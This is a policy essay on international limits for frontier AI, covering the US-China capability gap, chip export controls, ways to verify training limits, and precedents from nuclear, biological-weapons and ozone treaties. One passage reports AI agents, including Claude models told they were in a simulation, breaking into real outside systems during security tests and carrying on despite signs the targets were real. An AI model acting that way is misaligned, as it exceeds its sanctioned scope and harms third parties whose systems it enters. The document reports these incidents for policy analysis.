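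A shared cap requires a common way to measure models. A week before, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the pieces that actually came next. A model with a mean of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model with a mean of one in five has a perplexity of 5.

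The measure gives a single number, but Pachocki conceded that laboratories would struggle to compare results and that the measure misses some of what a model gains by reasoning step by step. A laboratory could therefore improve a model's reasoning and still stay within a cap on perplexity. OpenAI's figures came from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

OpenAI's wording covers Chinese laboratories, but without enforcement they would join only if they chose to. Chinese developers have sometimes gone further than their government. Zhipu AI joined company safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, although China did not join the governments' statement there, as Siddiqui and colleagues note. A limit on capability would burden a company much more than that pledge did, especially one trying to catch up.

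OpenAI's *AI policy window* predicts that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier. If Chinese laboratories stayed outside the limits and kept improving, American ones could wait at a threshold for perhaps a few months before they began to lose their lead.

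## How much a power that stays out or cheats can undo

How long American laboratories could wait depends on how far behind the Chinese ones are. Estimates of the gap made in 2026 range from about three months to a year, partly because researchers tested different abilities and partly because Chinese companies were catching up.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that score, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch's data end in December 2025, just after DeepSeek released V3.2. That model scored 144.6, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, released that April. The margins of error overlap, so a difference of a month or two in the lag doesn't mean much.

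The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek's next big model, V4 Pro, in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. That same month, Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Both can be right, because Stanford compared scores while CAISI estimated a time lag, and a small difference in scores can take many months to make up if scores rise slowly.

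Estimates of how far China trails the US in AI shrank after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. People had been debating a gap of six to nine months, but *Kimi K3*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, put it at three to five. Axios ran the story under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

That headline was wrong about hacking, the ability that most worries security officials. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser.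 Kimi K3 never took full control of its target, but the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not be able to get the same results from them.

Open-weight models are also catching up with closed models at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

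### Shares of computing power

China has kept up with much less computing power than the United States, though how much less depends on what you count. The first two rows below come from an Epoch AI analysis of customs records, reported by the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The third is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The last is from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, quoted by Li (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*.

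| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| AI computing power acquired in the first half of 2026 | 78% | Not given |
| Leading AI chips owned by companies at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled ones | Not given | Just over 5% |
| Computing capacity in general, September 2026 | 46% | 21% |

Wu's figures are for computing capacity in general, while Epoch's cover only AI. Epoch also found that China had about 18% of the world's AI chips but a lower share of computing power, because many of its chips were weaker types. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier (2026) estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

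Following the leading AI developers takes less computing power than leading does, so China need not lag by years even though it has only a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from November 2025, with 4.2 × 10^24 operations. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about sixteen times as high. GPT-5 scored higher, 150 against 145, but the practical difference between the models was far less than sixteenfold.

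### What a lead of some months allows

Suppose an American laboratory finds in January that its newest model can break into the systems that control power grids. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, one of them will probably have a model that can do the same in August. Until then, the laboratory can limit who uses its model, and power companies can use it to find and fix their weak spots. From August, the danger is contained only if the Chinese developer also limits who uses its model.

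The seven months start when the ability appears, so a laboratory that takes two months to notice it has five left. But Epoch and CAISI compare released models, so a developer that keeps a model in-house for three months before releasing it has a longer lead than their figures show, unless Chinese developers do the same.

The time helps more against some dangers than others. A software company can often fix a flaw in days, and the fix still works after an outsider catches up. Biological weapons have no such quick fix, and seven months is a short time to develop a vaccine or get every DNA supplier to screen its orders. Chinese models already contain a good deal of relevant knowledge. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, scored 38.6% on a virology test, compared with a human average of 22.6%, according to *Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security.

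A power that stays out does little damage to a standard whose members use their lead over it to make lasting repairs. It does much more damage to a standard that only keeps a dangerous ability rare, because that standard stops working once the outsider has the ability too.

### Open weights

An outsider that publishes its model can spread a dangerous ability without meaning any harm. Once people run the model on their own chips, its developer can't see what they ask it or suspend their accounts, and a modest number of training examples can be enough to remove its safeguards.

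Publication also gives everyone the ability sooner. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. In the power-grid example, criminals could be running a model with that ability on their own machines by May.

They might not even need to remove the safeguards, since Kimi K3's didn't prevent it from trying to write attack code in the joint British and American tests. A Chinese promise to test models before release would have limited value if developers could still publish the ones that did badly. American companies publish weights too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, so the same problem could arise in a country that had signed.

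By late 2026, officials were seeing the effects. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other companies' models. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that on 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

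This is good evidence that attackers use open models, but weaker evidence that a country's failure to sign an agreement caused the attacks. Attackers also got resold access to models that companies had tried to control. The British agency said that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. For now, a hospital can protect itself better by updating its software than by waiting for China to sign an agreement.

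### Holding outsiders back

If an outsider's progress depends on foreign supplies, the countries that have adopted a standard can try to lengthen the gap by cutting off those supplies. The United States made a serious attempt in November 2026, with a rule against renting computing power to Chinese companies.

American law had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since 2022, but not their remote use. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to the Commerce Department's old opinions that remote use isn't an export. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia even though it could not have bought the same chips for a data centre in Shanghai. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, said its new rule on remote access was meant to stop companies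 from getting round the restrictions this way.

The rule took effect on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

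"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips would reach that limit. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's strictest rules begin. They could match the training run for Kimi K2 Thinking in a little over five months. A Chinese company that stayed just under the limit could still train a respectable model by 2025 standards, but it could not match the frontier from that site alone. To prevent companies from combining small sites, the rule counts data centres as one if a network links them into a single system.

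Early reports suggest that Chinese laboratories are under pressure, though the chip rule isn't the main cause so far. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited unnamed people who said that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, had missed its November target for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5. One of them blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, which here means training on their models' answers. The chip rule could delay the launch further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also pointed to the combination of the chip rule and the distillation defences.

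Even if Moonshot's estimate is right, the company might fall only a few months further behind the frontier on average. Suppose each new model arrives four months behind the frontier, however often Moonshot releases one. With a release every six months, its best model is four to ten months behind, or seven on average. With a release every 12 months, it is four to 16 months behind, or ten on average. Doubling the interval therefore adds three months to the average gap. The gap would grow more if the shortage also made the models worse. Other Chinese companies could narrow China's overall gap by releasing models in the meantime.

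There is also evidence that Chinese developers can adapt. On 23 November, four days after the rule took effect, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. This is a developer's claim about its own product, but it fits the record of Chinese companies doing more with fewer chips.

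Chinese companies also get around export controls by buying smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly a third of the country's total. The new rule gives Chinese companies more reason to buy smuggled chips, because it makes computing power harder to rent.

American policy has been inconsistent too. In January 2026, the same bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had made it easier to sell certain chips to China by having applications reviewed case by case instead of presumptively refused. The November rule formally abolished the export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created. China could hardly tell from these changes what it would gain or lose by joining a standard, so the controls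 put little pressure on it to join.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the important question is how the gap would change if American laboratories slowed down. It divides Chinese capability into a part that comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and help from American models. If the American part is large, a pause in the United States would slow China as well, because there would be no newer models to learn from. If it is small, China would continue at nearly the same speed and overtake the United States. Nobody has published a reliable measurement of the two parts. The trouble at Z.AI suggests that distillation matters, but one late model is not enough evidence to tell how much.

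### Accidents in countries that take part

The earlier three-power example assumed that even powers that comply have some risk of causing a disaster, and an incident in 2026 supports that assumption. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Under a rule like the European Code's, which requires a first report within 15 days at most, Australia would have learned of the breach months earlier.

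Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted the signs that the targets were real and carried on. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

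None of these incidents involved an absent power. Australia would have benefited from an American duty to report incidents even if China had refused one. The incidents don't show that American laboratories are more careless than Chinese ones, because American laboratories may disclose more, and they have the models that are best at breaking into computer systems.

### How governments could catch a cheat

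A power that signs and then cheats can do more harm than one that stays out, because the others may relax their own precautions. The Soviet Union secretly kept a biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. Whether verification is possible depends on what the agreement limits.

The clearest case is a limit on training. Suppose the United States and China agree to use no more than 5 × 10^26 operations to train any model. That is Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025. Each country would declare its large data centres and the chips in them. The other would check that the list was complete, visit the sites, and confirm what the chips had been used for. Several kinds of evidence could help, but each could miss some violations.

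| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Large purchases and suspicious trade flows | Smuggled or secretly produced chips | Yes, but with wide margins of error |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large data centres and their power supplies | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are computing | Yes |
| Inspecting data centres | Missing or extra chips at declared sites | Undeclared sites, and most of what happened before the visit | Yes, if governments let inspectors in |
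| Checking training records | The size and content of a training run | Runs on chips outside the system | No, it needs new technology |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects that many people know about | Small, loyal teams | Yes, but the risk to them differs by country |
| Testing released models | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Models that a developer keeps to itself | Yes |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they require from the country under suspicion. A government can watch from space or study customs data without that country's permission, but it needs permission to inspect a data centre there. Other methods require countries to agree on changes to the chips themselves.

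Manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so a count can start there and use customs records to trace where the chips went. These records can reveal large discrepancies. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, so Epoch suspects that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips along that route.

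Finding the individual chips is much harder. Epoch estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s has been smuggled into China. The gap between those two figures, about 1.3 million H100s, would be enough for many large training runs. One hundred thousand H100s, again running at 40% of their top speed, could exceed the limit in about five months.

A higher limit is easier to check than a lower one. A power hiding 6,600 chips, 1% of Epoch's central estimate, would need about six years to exceed the limit of 5 × 10^26 operations, but only about six weeks if the limit were 10^25. As developers learn to get more from each operation, the limit would have to fall to keep the same effect, and each reduction would make it harder to check.

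**Intelligence.** With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 H100s use roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellite images can show the building, the cooling plant and the power lines. A site with 6,600 chips uses about 10 megawatts and looks like any other data centre. Satellite images also don't show whether a large site is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Intercepted messages might show this, but an agency that has them may not want to accuse anyone in public because doing so would reveal its sources.

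Inspectors could compare the chips' serial numbers with the country's declaration and seal the racks to show whether anyone had moved equipment. Arms control inspectors have long used similar methods. Secrecy limits what inspectors can check. They can count hardware without seeing the model weights, but a count doesn't show what the hardware was used for last month.

**Training records.** Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find out. It has roughly four steps:

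1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a small record of the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a log of the training run, including its data and settings.
3. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the log and repeat that part of the training.
4. They check that the result matches the records from the chips.

To lie about a training run, a developer would have to invent another history that led through the same weights, which should be very hard. Inspectors need to repeat only a small fraction of the training. But the chips must carry the right software, the developer must not be able to tamper with it, and the inspectors need somewhere to repeat the training without learning commercial secrets. The method also does not cover undeclared chips, so it depends on an accurate count of all chips.

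*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification. Some use security features inside the chips or separate monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, including whistleblowers. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the equipment.

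Whistleblowers could expose a secret frontier training run, since it needs engineers, data centre staff and managers, any of whom might talk. An agreement could offer them rewards, legal protection or asylum. But an engineer in California who reported a secret project would risk their career and perhaps a lawsuit, while one in China might risk prison. Whistleblowers would therefore probably expose American cheating more easily than Chinese cheating, and American negotiators would be sure to point this out.

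Combining detection methods makes violations harder to hide. If three methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, a violation would escape all three only one time in eight. But a government that is good at hiding a data centre from satellites is probably also good at keeping its staff quiet, so the real chance of escape would be higher.

A yearly inspection could come long after a country had finished a five-month training run, and the country would then have the model whatever the inspectors reported. A thief who copied a finished model would not need to train one. A limit on training therefore needs almost continuous monitoring and secure weights.

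Testing released models is the easiest way to check compliance, and it gets less attention than it deserves. The British and American institutes evaluated Kimi K3 within a week of its release, before Moonshot had published the weights. If China had promised that its developers would release only models with working safeguards, those tests would have shown that Kimi K3 broke the promise. Outsiders can examine open-weight models, the most dangerous kind to release, more thoroughly than any other kind.

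### Standards that need little checking

Some standards would survive without inspectors because each side loses by breaking them. If China left the weights of its best closed model unguarded, American spies and criminals could steal them, so a promise to guard them would need little enforcement. The same is true of a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control, which each president wants anyway. A promise never to publish weights would need more enforcement, because publishing wins a company users around the world.

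Shared terms and severity scales don't need enforcement either, because a country that used them wrongly would mostly confuse the people it was communicating with. Incident reporting is easier to undermine. A government gains when it warns a rival about a criminal group using AI, but if one of its own AI laboratories caused an accident, it may prefer to stay silent, as the Chinese authorities did about the SARS outbreak. Other countries would discover some of these incidents anyway because the victims would notice, though perhaps as late as Australia did.

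Limits on military use and on development depend most on verification, because a secret violation could bring a large advantage. Military limits may be the hardest to verify. If a country promises that an officer will approve each strike, that approval happens inside a command centre, and the same drone can fly with or without it. Even counting every chip in both countries would not show inspectors whether the promise was being kept.

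## What earlier treaties achieved without a major power

Governments have dealt with absent and cheating powers in treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer. How well those treaties worked depended heavily on which power was missing. France, which stayed out of the 1963 nuclear agreement, had only a small arsenal, but an agreement without the Soviet Union would have excluded one of the two main rivals in the arms race.

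### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed to a new UN commission that an international authority control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was running, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Soviet diplomats wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. In December the Soviet Union declined to endorse the plan, and it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

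The other countries could not have set up an authority with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work without the Soviet Union, because the authority would have been no use while a rival outside it was building a bomb. A worldwide ban on building superintelligence would have the same problem if a country capable of building it stayed out.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that a rival won't consider an AI proposal fair if it tries to make the proposer's dominance permanent. In another, Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the plan's failure on Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy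 and American domestic politics. With so many causes, nobody can say whether fairer terms would have saved the plan.

### Two treaties without France and China

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how to detect underground ones, and the Soviet Union resisted inspections. The Partial Test Ban Treaty they signed in 1963 therefore covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It took effect two months later, as soon as all three had ratified it.

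France and China refused to sign the treaty, which they saw as a way for the existing nuclear powers to keep their lead. China exploded its first bomb, in the open air, in October 1964. France carried out 22 atmospheric tests in the Pacific between 1966 and 1970, the largest of them 2.6 megatons.

French and Chinese tests in the atmosphere undid only a small part of what the treaty achieved. They totaled roughly 30 megatons, compared with about 400 from the three signatories before the ban. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found no clear case of a country violating a test-ban treaty it had joined. But the ban did not slow the arms race much, because the Americans and the Soviets moved their tests underground and carried out more of them than before.

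France and China never joined the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but both eventually stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and France moved its tests underground after 1974. China held its last atmospheric test in 1980.

France and China also stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) when it took effect in 1970. Members that renounce nuclear weapons get access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Almost all the countries without such weapons joined and kept their promise, according to Baker. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are nine. American promises to defend Germany, Japan and others also helped limit the number, because they gave those countries less reason to build a bomb.

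Some of the damage came from a power outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. American officials believed that in the early 1980s China gave Pakistan, also a non-member, a bomb design and enriched uranium. That helped Pakistan build a bomb, but it did not lead the treaty's members to abandon their promises.

France and China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, and joining required very little of them. The treaty recognizes any state that tested a bomb before 1967 as a nuclear power, so both could keep their weapons. In effect, its drafters had left room for them more than 20 years earlier. India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its bombs, and it has never joined.

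### How the Montreal Protocol enforced itself

The founders of the NPT could only wait for France and China to join, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987 put pressure on countries that stayed out. It requires countries to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Only about two dozen countries joined at first, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. India stayed out because it planned to make and use more CFCs, but today every UN member belongs.

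Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, attributes this success mainly to how the treaty dealt with "leakage", the movement of production from members to outsiders. The protocol limits both each country's production of CFCs and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A member therefore can't close a factory and import the same amount instead.

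The protocol also restricts trade with outsiders. *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), gave members a year to ban imports of CFCs from countries that had not joined. Members would later ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. They could exempt a country that met the treaty's limits and supplied the data to prove it, even if it never joined.

Trade sanctions often hurt the country that imposes them, which makes the threat of sanctions hard to believe. In this case members had a reason to carry out the threat, because the ban would protect their own companies from competitors who ignored the rules. Barrett writes that members never needed to impose the ban because the threat was enough.

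He describes joining such a treaty as a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what most others are doing. Suppose there are 100 countries, and each earns $1 million a year from trade with every other. Giving up CFCs costs a country $30 million a year, and members trade only with members. If 50 others have joined, a country that joins gains $50 million of trade with them, loses $49 million of trade with outsiders and pays the $30 million, which leaves it $29 million worse off. If 70 have joined, it gains $70 million, loses $29 million and pays $30 million, which leaves it $11 million better off. With these invented figures, joining becomes worthwhile once 65 others have joined, and the remaining countries should then follow.

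Payments make joining attractive sooner. If rich countries covered $20 million of the cost, the tipping point would fall from 65 members to 55. The real treaty has had such a fund since 1990, and rich countries had paid in $2.27 billion by July 2007. India joined in 1992, when its possible export markets were shrinking and members had promised it money. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that the payments also helped make the trade threat fair, because without them the threat could have forced countries with no interest in protecting the ozone layer to give up CFCs at their own expense. But somebody also has to make sure that the rich countries pay.

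Barrett thinks the same threat deters cheating. The worst a member can do is behave as if it had never joined, so if the others can credibly punish a country for staying out, they can also punish lesser violations, which need smaller penalties. When Russia said it might not comply, the other members hinted at trade restrictions, and the hint worked.

Other scholars put more weight on how easy the problem was. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to strong scientific agreement, the clear danger of skin cancer, available substitutes, and benefits so large that some influential countries would have acted alone. DuPont, the leading American manufacturer, could also profit from replacements. But Stephen Andersen, who worked on the issue at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Inside Climate News that the industry opposed the treaty until countries signed it,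 and only then revealed how many alternatives it had. Low costs probably made the agreement possible, but they don't explain why India changed its mind.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, agreed in 1997, had no comparable threat, and the United States stayed out. According to Barrett, Canada and Japan then worried about leakage and would ratify only if they got generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests. The American absence therefore weakened the terms for the remaining countries. Even so, by 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30% above its target.

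### How many must join before a treaty starts

Negotiators can protect the first countries to join a treaty by having it take effect only once enough others have ratified it. The ratification rules they have chosen vary widely.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Time before it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | 2 months |
| Non-Proliferation, 1968 | The same three and 40 others | 20 months |
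| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The same three and 19 others | 3 years |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 states with two thirds of world consumption | 15 months |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 states, including industrialized ones with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions | 7 years |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | 44 named states | Still waiting after 30 years |

Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the Montreal Protocol could not take effect until countries representing most of the market had joined, but the rule gave no single country a veto. Kyoto's rule gave Russia a veto once the United States withdrew, because the remaining industrialized countries could not reach the 55% threshold without Russia. Russia did not ratify until late 2004.

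The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also covers underground tests, shows the risk of making a treaty wait for every state on a list. It cannot take effect until all 44 listed states, which helped to negotiate it and had nuclear reactors, have ratified it (*History of the Treaty*, UN disarmament office, UNODA). Critics already thought in the summer of 1996 that this rule endangered the treaty (Peace and Health Blog, 2026).

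The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. Russia ratified it, as Arab News' *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes, but revoked its ratification in 2023. These nine states are preventing the treaty from entering into force, though nearly all the others want it and 179 have ratified it.

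The test ban treaty has been useful even though it hasn't taken effect. Its worldwide sensor network already operates and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Since India and Pakistan tested in 1998, North Korea is the only country known to have set off a nuclear test explosion. The great powers have thus followed a norm against testing, although the treaty doesn't legally bind them. But members can't demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect, and the norm may be weakening. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned in 2026 that one country's return to testing could lead others to test in response (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

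The effect of a similar rule for AI would depend on what it counted. The Montreal Protocol had to cover two thirds of CFC consumption before it could take effect. If an AI treaty had to cover two thirds of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, it could take effect without China, which has 15%, but not without the United States, which has 75%. China's membership would be necessary only if the threshold were above 85%, and such a threshold would also let China hold out for better terms.

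### The Biological Weapons Convention

A treaty can also fail to restrain a major military power even when every such power it needs has formally joined. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it to. Britain, which had also given up these weapons, proposed a worldwide ban. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the British draft included on-site inspections and a ban on research. The Americans and the Soviets removed both when they negotiated the final text.

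At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. It grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities. Some of the factories were kept ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if the government expected a major war.

In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) attributes the decision partly to the state of Soviet biology, which had little to do with the United States. The field had fallen behind, and scientists used the promise of new weapons to get the government to fund genetic engineering. American deception may have made matters worse. Until mid-1971, a double agent told the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. Leitenberg doubts that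 this influenced the Soviet decision, but it was a foolish message to send to a country about to sign a ban.

Western governments got their best evidence from the head of a Soviet laboratory who defected in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow to stop as many as 15 times in 14 months. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and agreed to open the military laboratories, but the talks on access collapsed in 1996. Russia later again denied ever having had an offensive programme, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

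*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from past security agreements, argues that the lack of formal verification in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention allowed violations. But if Britain had insisted on inspections, the Soviet Union might never have signed. The negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had faced the same difficulty and banned only the tests they could detect. The 1972 negotiators kept a broad ban but gave up the means of checking compliance, and their treaty did much worse.

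The United States did not restart its biological weapons programme when it learned of the Soviet one. It had given up these weapons for its own reasons and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country may keep a safeguard it wants anyway even if a rival cheats, which is the main hope behind parallel measures on AI.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

The nuclear treaties that worked for decades without France and China included both superpowers. They are good evidence for an AI agreement that includes the United States and China but leaves out countries such as France or the United Arab Emirates. They are much weaker evidence for limits on AI development that leave out China, whose position is closer to the Soviet Union's in 1946 than to France's in 1963. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) makes a similar assumption about membership in its example, where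 the NATO countries and China sign a limit on the computing power used in training while some weaker states stay out.

The NPT's members could wait 22 years for France and China to join, but an AI coalition would have much less time if a rival were only months behind. Finke imagines an outsider that gets enough chips to match the signatories and starts building a data centre. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so he recommends letting members leave on four months' notice. This would keep them ahead of the outsider, but one determined outsider could then end the agreement within a year. The Montreal Protocol's members adjusted or amended their treaty seven times in its first 11 years, about once every 19 months. Even that pace may be too slow for AI, because companies release new models every few months.

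**Copying.** China's first bomb contained about 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which took an industrial plant to produce. Someone who stole the design would still have needed the uranium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. An outsider can therefore do more damage to an AI agreement by leaking or publishing a model than France could do to the NPT by testing a bomb. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues raise this problem, although they favour controlling chips much as the nuclear powers control uranium. Copying can also improve safety, since a country can adopt another's safety test or software fix without joining an agreement.

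A nuclear explosion shakes the ground or leaves fallout, while a training run looks from outside like any other work in a data centre. Secret violations of a limit on AI training would therefore be harder to detect than nuclear tests, and without verification, the limit could be violated as the biological weapons treaty was. Hatz reports that Baker is more hopeful and thinks verification could become about as manageable for AI as it was for nuclear weapons, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in time.

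Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, so a government that signed a treaty was promising to control its own staff. A government that signs an AI treaty must also control private companies, which may lobby against the rules or move abroad. But companies can come to support rules they once opposed, as DuPont did with limits on CFCs. A developer that already protects its model weights well might welcome a rule that forces competitors to spend the same money. It has no such reason to welcome a cap on capability, because nothing else it could sell would be as profitable as a better model.

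This also limits what AI negotiators can borrow from Montreal. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international body to develop advanced AI, cites the protocol as a precedent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recommends similar financial arrangements, but warns that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and brings quicker competitive gains. If safety rules drove customers to cheaper models from countries outside the agreement, members would have the same motive to restrict trade that made Montreal's threat credible. But they would struggle to enforce the restrictions, because customs officers can't stop people from downloading models.

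*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the NPT as its model instead, and proposes switching off violators' chips as well as restricting their trade. Critics doubt that the nuclear model can work for AI. Klyman and Piliero, among others in Hatz's review, object that AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy. A country could give up nuclear weapons and still have nuclear power, but the same chips and often the same model serve both harmless and dangerous uses of AI. Other critics add that there has been no AI disaster to unite governments as Hiroshima did.

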